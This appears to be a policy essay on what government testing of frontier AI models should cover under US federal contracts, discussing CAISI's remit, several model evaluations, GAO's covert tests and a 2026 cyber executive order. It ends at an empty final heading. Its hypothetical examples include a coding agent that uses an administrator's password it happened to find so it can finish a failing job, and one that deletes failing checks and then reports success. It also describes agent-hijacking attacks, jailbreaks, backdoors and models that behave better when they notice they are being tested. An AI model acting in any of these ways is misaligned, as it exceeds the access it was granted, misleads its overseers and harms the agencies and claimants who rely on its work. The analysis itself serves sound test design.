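# What government testing under federal AI contracts should cover

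## Testing as a condition of federal AI contracts

US federal agencies buy artificial intelligence by contract, as they do other software, and can attach conditions to the purchase. A testing condition requires an AI supplier to let the government test its model. Proposals for such conditions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of their release, which a handful of companies build and sell to both the public and the government. A company that refuses the test (or, in stricter versions, fails it) loses the federal sale but can still sell to other customers.

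The likely tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Most of the documents discussed below call it CAISI.

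CAISI already tests some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed more recently, according to the Reuters report *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which fits the national-security remit that CAISI received in 2025. A developer can decline to take part without losing government customers, but a testing condition would make federal contracts depend on taking part.

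A law reaches further than a contract condition because it binds every developer above some threshold, including those that sell nothing to agencies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shared a draft of such a law with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that it poses a near-term risk of enormous damage or mass casualties. An agency can decline to buy a model without proving this, although procurement law limits what a contract can demand.

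A law would reach further than contracts, but contracts matter mainly because Congress has not passed one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision at the start of December, possibly without its Republican co-author. It was also unclear what legal authority would let a president acting alone force developers through a review system, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) pointed out when the White House was considering one in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes the executive order that followed in June as "technically voluntary". The executive branch does, however, buy goods and services every day.

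The weakness of testing through federal contracts is that it covers only companies that have them. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, but left out Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military uses of Claude. A testing condition in those agreements would not have applied to Anthropic, even though the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos model had prompted Washington's discussion of testing. CAISI's voluntary agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, did not depend on a sale to the government.

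### Federal contracts as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal contract or procurement rule was publicly known to require a CAISI test. One may exist, since the full texts of many contracts are never made public. Congress also had not finished the annual defense bill, which could still include such a requirement.

Some existing contract terms come close to requiring testing. A new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, reserves a right to run automated assessments of a language model for safety, among other things. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mentions no role for CAISI in these assessments. The Defense Department's contract language on "unbiased" AI provides for documentation requests and gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about suspect outputs,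 according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Defense Department's terms concern accuracy and political neutrality, so a model could satisfy all of them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand uses the Pentagon's purchasing power more directly. It would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, they would have to report on their security practices, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does), thefts and sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate. This is a reporting condition, though, so the Pentagon would learn only what a company had noticed and chosen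 to classify as reportable. A government test could find problems the company had missed.

### The proposal of May 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposed making federal contracts depend on a safety review. Its president, Brad Carson, prompted by Mythos, wrote to President Trump on 11 May 2026 to ask that the government review frontier models before their release. He suggested three ways to give the review force quickly. CAISI and NIST would develop the evaluation methods. Developers would have to report on certain risks under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Federal contracts would depend on the developer completing the evaluation and receiving a "greenlight" for release.

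ARI would apply the regime to developers rather than to individual models. A developer would be covered if it had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or if it was a frontier developer with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI. ARI's reason is that a system's abilities come from the model, the software around it and the computing power behind it, so a threshold based only on the model may soon be out of date.

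The letter proposes testing for more risks than the press coverage of it suggests. Godoy mentioned cyberattacks and weapons development. Carson endorsed the focus on cyber and asked the government to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats "at a minimum". He also listed further areas that "should be considered" for review, including autonomous harmful conduct, self-replication, attempts to subvert human oversight, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The firm part of the request is therefore fairly close to what CAISI's voluntary agreements already cover, and testing how a model behaves on its own initiative is optional.

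ARI asked for one evaluation of a model before deployment. Its letter does not cover versions that a company later trains further for a particular agency, or retesting after an update. For problems after deployment, it relies on incident reporting. On this point, Carson argued that a check before release cannot be enough because a serious security failure can happen whether or not a company has released its model, as the unauthorised access to Mythos showed.

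The letter does not specify which office would approve models or what standard they would have to meet. CAISI would have at least an advisory role, and the national laboratories might have one too. The letter also leaves unclear whether a contract depends on approval of the model being sold or of everything the developer makes. Godoy interpreted it as a condition on the company. Under that interpretation, an agency that wants a developer's approved model may have to wait until a newer one also passes review, which seems a heavy requirement for buying the older one.

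In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), that relies on a statute for the largest developers and contains no contract condition. The omission probably isn't a rejection of the contract idea, which Carson had offered as something the administration could enforce immediately. The blueprint includes misalignment and loss of control in one of five mandatory risk areas, whereas ARI's letter, written no more than three months earlier, had treated these behavioural risks as extras. Evaluation also continues after release, and the government's examiners should expect to review more cases of "significant fine-tuning".

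### What to test for

To set the scope of a testing condition, drafters have to decide what the government tests for, which version of the model it tests, and when it tests again.

An agency that pays out benefits might want a coding agent to maintain its payment software. Such an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, for instance to edit files and run commands. The agency's worry about cyberattacks could lead to any of three quite different tests.

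A capability test measures whether the agent can write an attack. Testers try everything they know, often switching off the protections, to get the agent to find a flaw in a practice server and write code that exploits it.

In a safeguard test, the protections are back on and the testers act as a malicious user. They check, for example, whether a disgruntled contractor could persuade the agent to write the attack by claiming that it is an authorised drill, or by splitting the request into pieces that each look harmless.

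In a propensity test, testers give the agent an ordinary task without asking it to attack anything. For example, they might assign a payment job that keeps failing because the agent lacks access to a database, and leave an administrator's password where the agent can find it. They then observe whether the agent reports the obstacle and stops, or uses the password to continue.

One test's result cannot substitute for another's, with one exception. If the agent cannot write an attack even when testers push it as hard as possible, no user can get one from it and it will not launch one unasked, so the capability test is enough for that risk. This assumes that the testers pushed hard enough, which is never certain. If the agent can write an attack, the capability result does little to measure the danger to this agency, which must rely on the other tests. Good safeguards also don't show whether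 the agent would launch an attack unasked, because a filter that screens users' requests for malice will find none in "please fix the payment job", whatever the agent does while carrying out that request.

Some bad behaviour also requires no skill beyond what the agency is paying for, so no capability threshold would catch it. For example, an agent might delete the checks its code fails, then report that everything passes. This is probably the best reason to test for more than national-security capabilities.

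The best reason to hesitate is that propensity is hard to measure. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so an agent could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass. The payment job would pass such a check too, because the borrowed password appears only in the record of the agent's steps. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, a problem called evaluation awareness.

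### Which version, and when

An AI model has several layers by the time an agency uses it. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text and other data. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further to follow instructions and refuse some of them, which changes the weights. The developer or another firm may fine-tune it again for one customer. The finished product also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), tools such as a command line or a search over the agency's files, and filters that block certain requests and answers. A change in any layer can alter what the product does, even if the weights stay the same.

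Different companies may supply the layers. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a common case in which one vendor develops the model, another hosts it and a third builds it into the application that the agency sees. The law firm Jenner & Block found that the June draft of the GSA clause listed training data, fine-tuning, reference documents, system prompts and other configuration choices as ways to slip ideological content into a model's answers. Any of these could also make a coding agent more reckless or more careful.

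The version of a model that testers need depends partly on what they are testing. To learn the most that a model can do, testers want it without filters and with good tools. A safeguard test is useful only if it uses the filters the agency will have. An agent's propensity, or how it tends to behave, depends on the instructions, tools and permissions it gets in its job, so a test of the public product may be a poor guide to an agent with access to a benefits database.

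The government could test a system once before its public release or before signing the contract, and then again on a fixed schedule or after every material change, meaning a change large enough under the contract to trigger a notice or a new test. But someone can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, so testers couldn't keep up if every edit counted as material. If almost no edits counted, the agency would end up with a certificate for a version it no longer runs.

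### Capacity, consent and usefulness for safety

Capacity is one of three criteria for judging how far a condition should go. It means whether the government has the people, money, computing power and methods to finish the tests in time for the results to matter. A contract clause can immediately create a duty to test without providing anyone to do the testing.

A testing condition needs developers' consent, because the supplier has to sign the contract. Federal money gives the government some leverage, but it is limited. According to Vincent, the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier companies were worth up to $200 million each. ARI's revenue threshold starts at $500 million a year, and a company well above it could turn down such a contract if the test threatened to delay a major release or expose its trade secrets.

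A test is useful for safety if the agency would learn something new about the model's safety from the result and could act on it. A broad test with vague results can be of little use, and so can a precise test of the wrong version of the model.

The criteria conflict. Developers would probably consent to a condition limited to cyber and weapons capabilities, since five large ones have already agreed to roughly that. For the same reason, the condition might add little. Its main effect would be to hold those developers to the tests if they later changed their minds, and to cover suppliers that never signed.

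## The national-security remit CAISI was given in 2025

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept the office but renamed it and gave it new instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties for the center. Lutnick presented this as a break with the past and complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the core function as largely the same before and after.

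CAISI's duties come from a press statement. As of May 2026 CAISI had no permanent legal standing, Tom's Hardware reported, and Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. A commerce secretary could therefore change the remit by issuing another statement. A supplier that agreed to "testing within CAISI's remit" would be accepting testing whose scope the government could later expand or narrow.

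Judging by the public wording, the renaming in autumn 2026 did not change the substance of the center's remit. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. On the center's current NIST page, the duty concerning American dominance of international "AI standards" now refers to "SI standards".

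### The six duties

A testing condition would build mainly on CAISI's duty to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus this work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Limiting CAISI to unclassified evaluations leaves classified work to other agencies, presumably the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, with which CAISI has a separate duty to coordinate. The department did not define "demonstrable", but it probably wanted to steer CAISI away from risks that are so far only theoretical.

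CAISI must also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and track how widely people use foreign ones. It must look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a model, to be set off by a trigger such as a particular phrase or date.

The remaining duties involve little testing of their own. CAISI helps the rest of NIST write security guidelines and voluntary standards, and it represents the United States in opposing foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. This second duty raises a question about independence, because an office that defends American AI companies against foreign regulators may be reluctant to announce that an American model has failed a test. CAISI has found serious vulnerabilities in at least one American product, but it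 was the developer, OpenAI, that chose to publicise them.

### Whether the remit excludes propensity tests

A supplier could make a decent argument from the text for keeping propensity tests out of its contract. The testing duty covers "capabilities", and a tendency to deceive people or exceed a task isn't a capability in the ordinary sense. The text mentions covert misbehaviour by a model only in the duty about adversaries' systems, and Commerce could easily have added American models there if it had wanted CAISI to check them too.

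This reading probably goes too far. "Such as" introduces examples, so the list of risks is open. According to the statement's opening, the change is also meant to find "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". An American coding agent that broke into a database on its own initiative would surely be a threat within a US system, and it would also be a cybersecurity risk, the first example on the list. A behaviour that has already caused an incident outside the laboratory is also "demonstrable".

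So the remit seems to permit propensity tests on American models without instructing CAISI to run any. This matters a lot in a small office, where staff will do the work Commerce has assigned before anything else. If a contract requires only cooperation with CAISI's national-security evaluations, the parties could dispute whether that includes propensity tests, so a drafter who wants such tests should name them.

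The duty about backdoors also makes it hard to claim that propensity testing is foreign to CAISI's work. To find a backdoor, testers can give a model ordinary tasks under many conditions and watch for harmful acts that nobody requested. A propensity test works in much the same way, though the suspected cause is different. Somebody planted the backdoor, so there is a trigger to search for, whereas a habit of cutting corners can arise from training without anyone intending it and may need no trigger.

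### The AI Action Plan and the question of publication

The White House expanded CAISI's remit in its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI is to lead national-security assessments of models, and that regulators are to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. The instruction to regulators could give test results consequences for developers, but it concerns the enforcement of existing law and doesn't make testing a condition of a sale.

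In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models, despite the instruction to publish. CAISI still released an assessment of a Chinese model in July, but by November it had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.

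A testing condition could still be useful if the results were kept secret, because they have to reach the buyer but not necessarily the public. But a contracting officer at a benefits agency is unlikely to work with the officials who see CAISI's unpublished findings, so the condition would have to specify who gets the results and in how much detail. Without publication, outside researchers also can't tell whether the tests were demanding enough.

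### The agreements with five developers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that the center later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

The terms are fairly generous to the government. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators can test models before release and after deployment. Experts from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" of the 2025 statement.

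Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A contract could easily fail to secure these versions. If its testing condition required only "access to the model", a reluctant supplier could hand over the public version, which is less than CAISI now gets from willing developers.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down by developer or by risk, so it shows little more than that CAISI can do this work at some volume.

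Within a week of the May signing, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website. Reuters found that the link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's site, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately responded to a request for comment. NIST's site has a release with the same date, so the public lost little information. But that release only summarises the agreements, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the developers have consented to propensity tests.

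OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by September 2025 CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. In July 2025 the two began working on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new flaws that, under certain circumstances, would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

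At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. Then the team combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows those instead of its user's. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. A test of the model alone would probably have missed this, because the attack also relied on conventional flaws in the software around the model. An agency buys the whole product, so it would want a test that covers all of it.

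Anthropic has given American and British government researchers access to Claude at different stages of development, and to the classifier system that filters out misuse. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found several hidden-instruction attacks that got past Claude's protections. A developer benefits from learning of such vulnerabilities privately, but it might be less forthcoming if each one could lead to the loss of a federal contract.

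### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI published its most detailed early work under the new remit on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

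The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. NIST also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Cost falls within CAISI's duty to track international competition, though it has little to do with safety.

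The security tests are more relevant to what a testing condition should cover. CAISI had already tested methods for measuring hijacking on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST, the set-up came from a framework called AgentDojo. An agent works in a simulated office, travel service, Slack workspace or bank, with simulated tools for each. The testers plant an attacker's instructions in the data and see whether the agent carries them out.

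In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents built on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details, all in simulation. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so the rate for DeepSeek's model may still be low. CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

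Hijacking is close to a propensity, since the agent does something its user never asked for, but it does so because an attacker wrote hidden instructions. If a payment agent emails a password to a stranger because of instructions in a supplier's invoice, a hijacking test could have caught the weakness. If the agent uses an administrator's password because the job keeps failing, there is no attacker, and a good hijacking score is little evidence of whether this will happen.

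CAISI came closer to measuring a true propensity when it asked the models political questions. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST. The testers recorded which way the model's answers leaned without instructing it to take the party's side. So CAISI has tested how models tend to behave, at least on a subject that Commerce had told it to study.

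The comparison with American models needs some caution. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the developer's online service. CAISI acknowledged in a later report that tests through an online service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Lutnick also used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a 94% to 8% gap is hard to dismiss. But a report that ranks foreign models against American ones can lead a buyer to think the American ones are safe.

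CAISI also helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. A contract that demanded zero successful hijackings would therefore have excluded all 13. A drafter would have to set a tolerable success rate for a stated amount of attacker effort, and there is no obvious figure.

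### Capabilities and safeguards in GLM-5.2

In July 2026, despite the reported order to stop, CAISI released a report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how the center separates a capability test from a safeguard test.

One of CAISI's cyber tests gives a model known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A program checks whether each exploit works, which leaves little room to dispute the result and makes cyber capability comparatively easy to write into a contract.

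Even so, these scores are lower bounds. CAISI tested the American models with the outer filters off, but it kept the refusals that developers had trained into the weights, so a model might have declined some steps it could perform. Spending limits have a similar effect. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, CAISI capped how much text an agent could process on each task, as NIST explains. An attacker with more money could let the agent work longer.

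For the safeguard test, CAISI used the American models with the filters that public users get. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required developing an exploit step by step. Its refusals seem to depend more on malicious wording than on the nature of the work. An agency that saw only the first result would think the model was well protected.

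The report has no section on what GLM-5.2 does unprompted. This is odd, because the 2025 statement expressly tells CAISI to consider covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, which include GLM-5.2. CAISI may have looked for such behaviour and not published its findings. It may also have lacked a good method, or spent its time on cyber tests, which are quicker to score.

### DualChem and the covert tests by Congress's watchdog

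In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI under a research partnership that began in February 2025. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions are dual-use, meaning the answers could help either an honest chemist or someone planning harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%.

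The models' judgement was poorer than those scores suggest. Even when a model recognised a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

This is hard to turn into a contract condition. A chemist at a federal laboratory would want many of these answers, so a model that refused them all would be safe but of little use to that buyer. Accuracy on written questions also doesn't show uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare people who use the model with people who don't. Because Scale keeps the questions private to stop developers from training on them, a supplier that failed would also have trouble checking why.

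The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested safeguards very differently. In spring 2026, without telling the developers, its investigators used ordinary access to Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to see whether they could get help planning an attack. They randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four platforms responded by refusing requests, deleting information or suspending accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk. GAO published the results on 18 November but withheld the prompts and methods.

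The tests prove less than the headlines suggested. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the platforms. According to FedScoop, Anthropic also objected that GAO had measured no baseline, so the tests can't show how much the models added to what a determined person could find elsewhere. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced three ChatGPT responses violating its policies.

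One success is still enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and GAO found this failure in the product that any paying customer would get. CAISI's agreements don't guarantee that it will test that same product. A developer that knows the government is testing can supply a particular version and watch the accounts involved. A testing condition could give CAISI deep access before the sale and also let it make unannounced checks on the delivered product afterwards. Developers would probably find the checks harder to accept, since their normal rules forbid much of what a tester has to attempt.

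GAO's imagined attacker was a member of the public with an account. Preventing such a person from getting attack plans out of the public chatbot does little to make a benefits agency safer. If the government makes passing such a test a condition of the agency's purchase, it is using its buying power to protect everyone else. That may be a good idea, but it is a different purpose from checking whether the agency's own software is sound.

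### The remit applied to the payment agent

A condition limited to this remit would give the agency with the payment software a good answer on whether its coding agent can write an attack. It would also give a reasonable estimate of how easily an outsider could hijack the agent through a document, provided that CAISI tested the agent with the tools and permissions it has at work. Such a test is at least conceivable, because CAISI began working with the General Services Administration in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

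Testing for the borrowed password is harder, but the remit allows it and CAISI already has much of the equipment. Its hijacking benchmark puts agents in a simulated workplace with email, a calendar, documents and working tools. Testers could remove the attacker and simulate the failing payment job instead. The difficult part would be interpreting the results, such as deciding whether one misuse in 200 runs is acceptable, or whether the agent behaved well because it had recognised the simulation.

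The agent that deletes failing checks and reports success falls outside the remit more clearly. CAISI's staff know about this sort of conduct, since the center's NIST page lists a research post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". Such cheating matters to CAISI because it corrupts the scores its other findings depend on. In a benefits system, the damage would be wrong payments to claimants, which few people would call a national-security risk. An agency that wants a test for this conduct will have to ask for one in its own contract and find someone to run it.

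## The 2026 executive order that limits testing to cyber capabilities

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for testing of only one kind of risk, that an AI model could help someone break into computers. This is the narrowest scope now in use. CAISI's 2025 mandate lists cyber, biological and chemical risks and leaves room for others. The order sets no conditions on federal purchases, but someone drafting a modest testing condition could borrow the order's scope or require suppliers to go through its review.

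### How the review works

Section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments 60 days to set up the review. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

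The departments had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order contains no figure for the threshold. It requires the government to "maintain" the benchmark, presumably so that it keeps up with the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

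The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

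Designation under Section 3 means that a model is very good at hacking, and it leads to an invitation to share the model early. The section does not provide for the government to approve or reject a model, so a contract that required suppliers to "pass" this review would require something the order doesn't define.

The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a small role. The three departments must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they set up the benchmark and framework. But the order does not name NIST among those the NSA's director must consult on the determination, and it never mentions CAISI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision.

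In practice, CAISI may do more than the order covers. In August, people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CAISI also keeps its own agreements with developers and its work outside cyber, such as the chemistry benchmark with Scale AI.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies three days later. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those who attended nevertheless agreed to the arrangement, and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

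CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the text, according to Semafor.

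The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure.

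The government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Seven pages is too short for a detailed test protocol, so the benchmark is probably in another document. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently treating some model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework. They drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

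The White House had apparently not released the framework by early December, so outsiders could not check whether it contained terms on retesting or on sales to agencies.

### Whether the order rules out a testing condition

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. A supplier could argue that a compulsory test before a federal sale amounts to preclearance.

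The wording is narrower than that. It limits what officials can do relying on section 3, not what they can do under other laws. An outright ban would be worded something like "no agency shall require". The clause also concerns whether a company may release a model, and a company that refuses an agency's test can still sell its model to everyone else. The supplier's best support in the text is the word "distribution", since a sale to an agency does distribute the model. But a customer that sets terms for its own purchase isn't deciding who else may have the product.

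Section 5 of the order further weakens the supplier's argument because it preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including their authority to set terms for what they buy. The no-licensing clause therefore probably neither creates a testing condition nor bars one. An agency that wanted such a condition would need authority under procurement law to impose it.

Some versions of a testing condition would still conflict with the order's policy. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed tying contracts to a government "greenlight" for a model's release. If an agency refused to buy from a developer until the government had approved a public release, it would be using the contract to obtain roughly the preclearance that the order disclaims. A clause requiring suppliers to join the August framework would make a voluntary scheme compulsory for them, on terms that the contracting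 officer, and perhaps the supplier, had never read.

A supplier could make little use of section 3(c) in court, because section 5 also says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Officials would mostly have to settle disputes over section 3(c) among themselves, and the White House could overrule an agency it thought had gone too far.

The existing review may also not be fully voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The government has other ways to pressure developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers who remember this may not feel free to decline an invitation, regardless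 of section 3(c).

### The case for one classified domain

A program can score cyber tests, as in CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, so two teams can agree on whether a model has passed a threshold. A comparable threshold for deceit is much harder to set. Testing only one domain also gives testers some chance of finishing within 30 days, though the Congressional Research Service lists an overly short review among the scheme's possible gaps.

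The NSA has staff with security clearances who know how real attackers work. They can presumably test a model against classified weaknesses. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose American AI Security Act would make government reviews mandatory, believes outside testing organisations lack the clearances to replace those reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

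Some results are also dangerous to publish. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems. Naming them would have shown attackers where to look before anyone had fixed the problem.

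Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy on similar grounds. It argues that the review is useful mainly for giving the government a head start on what is coming, and that nobody seriously expects it to certify a model as safe. That is a fair defence of the order as a way to warn the government. It is much less help to buyers who would make the review a condition of purchase, because they want to know whether the product is safe enough for the job.

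The government can also keep test results secret while publishing the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government should hide details that could help an attacker, but argues that there is no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria. This seems right for most of the framework. The exact threshold may be an exception, because a developer could use it to try to keep a model's score just below the cutoff.

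### One agency as author and judge

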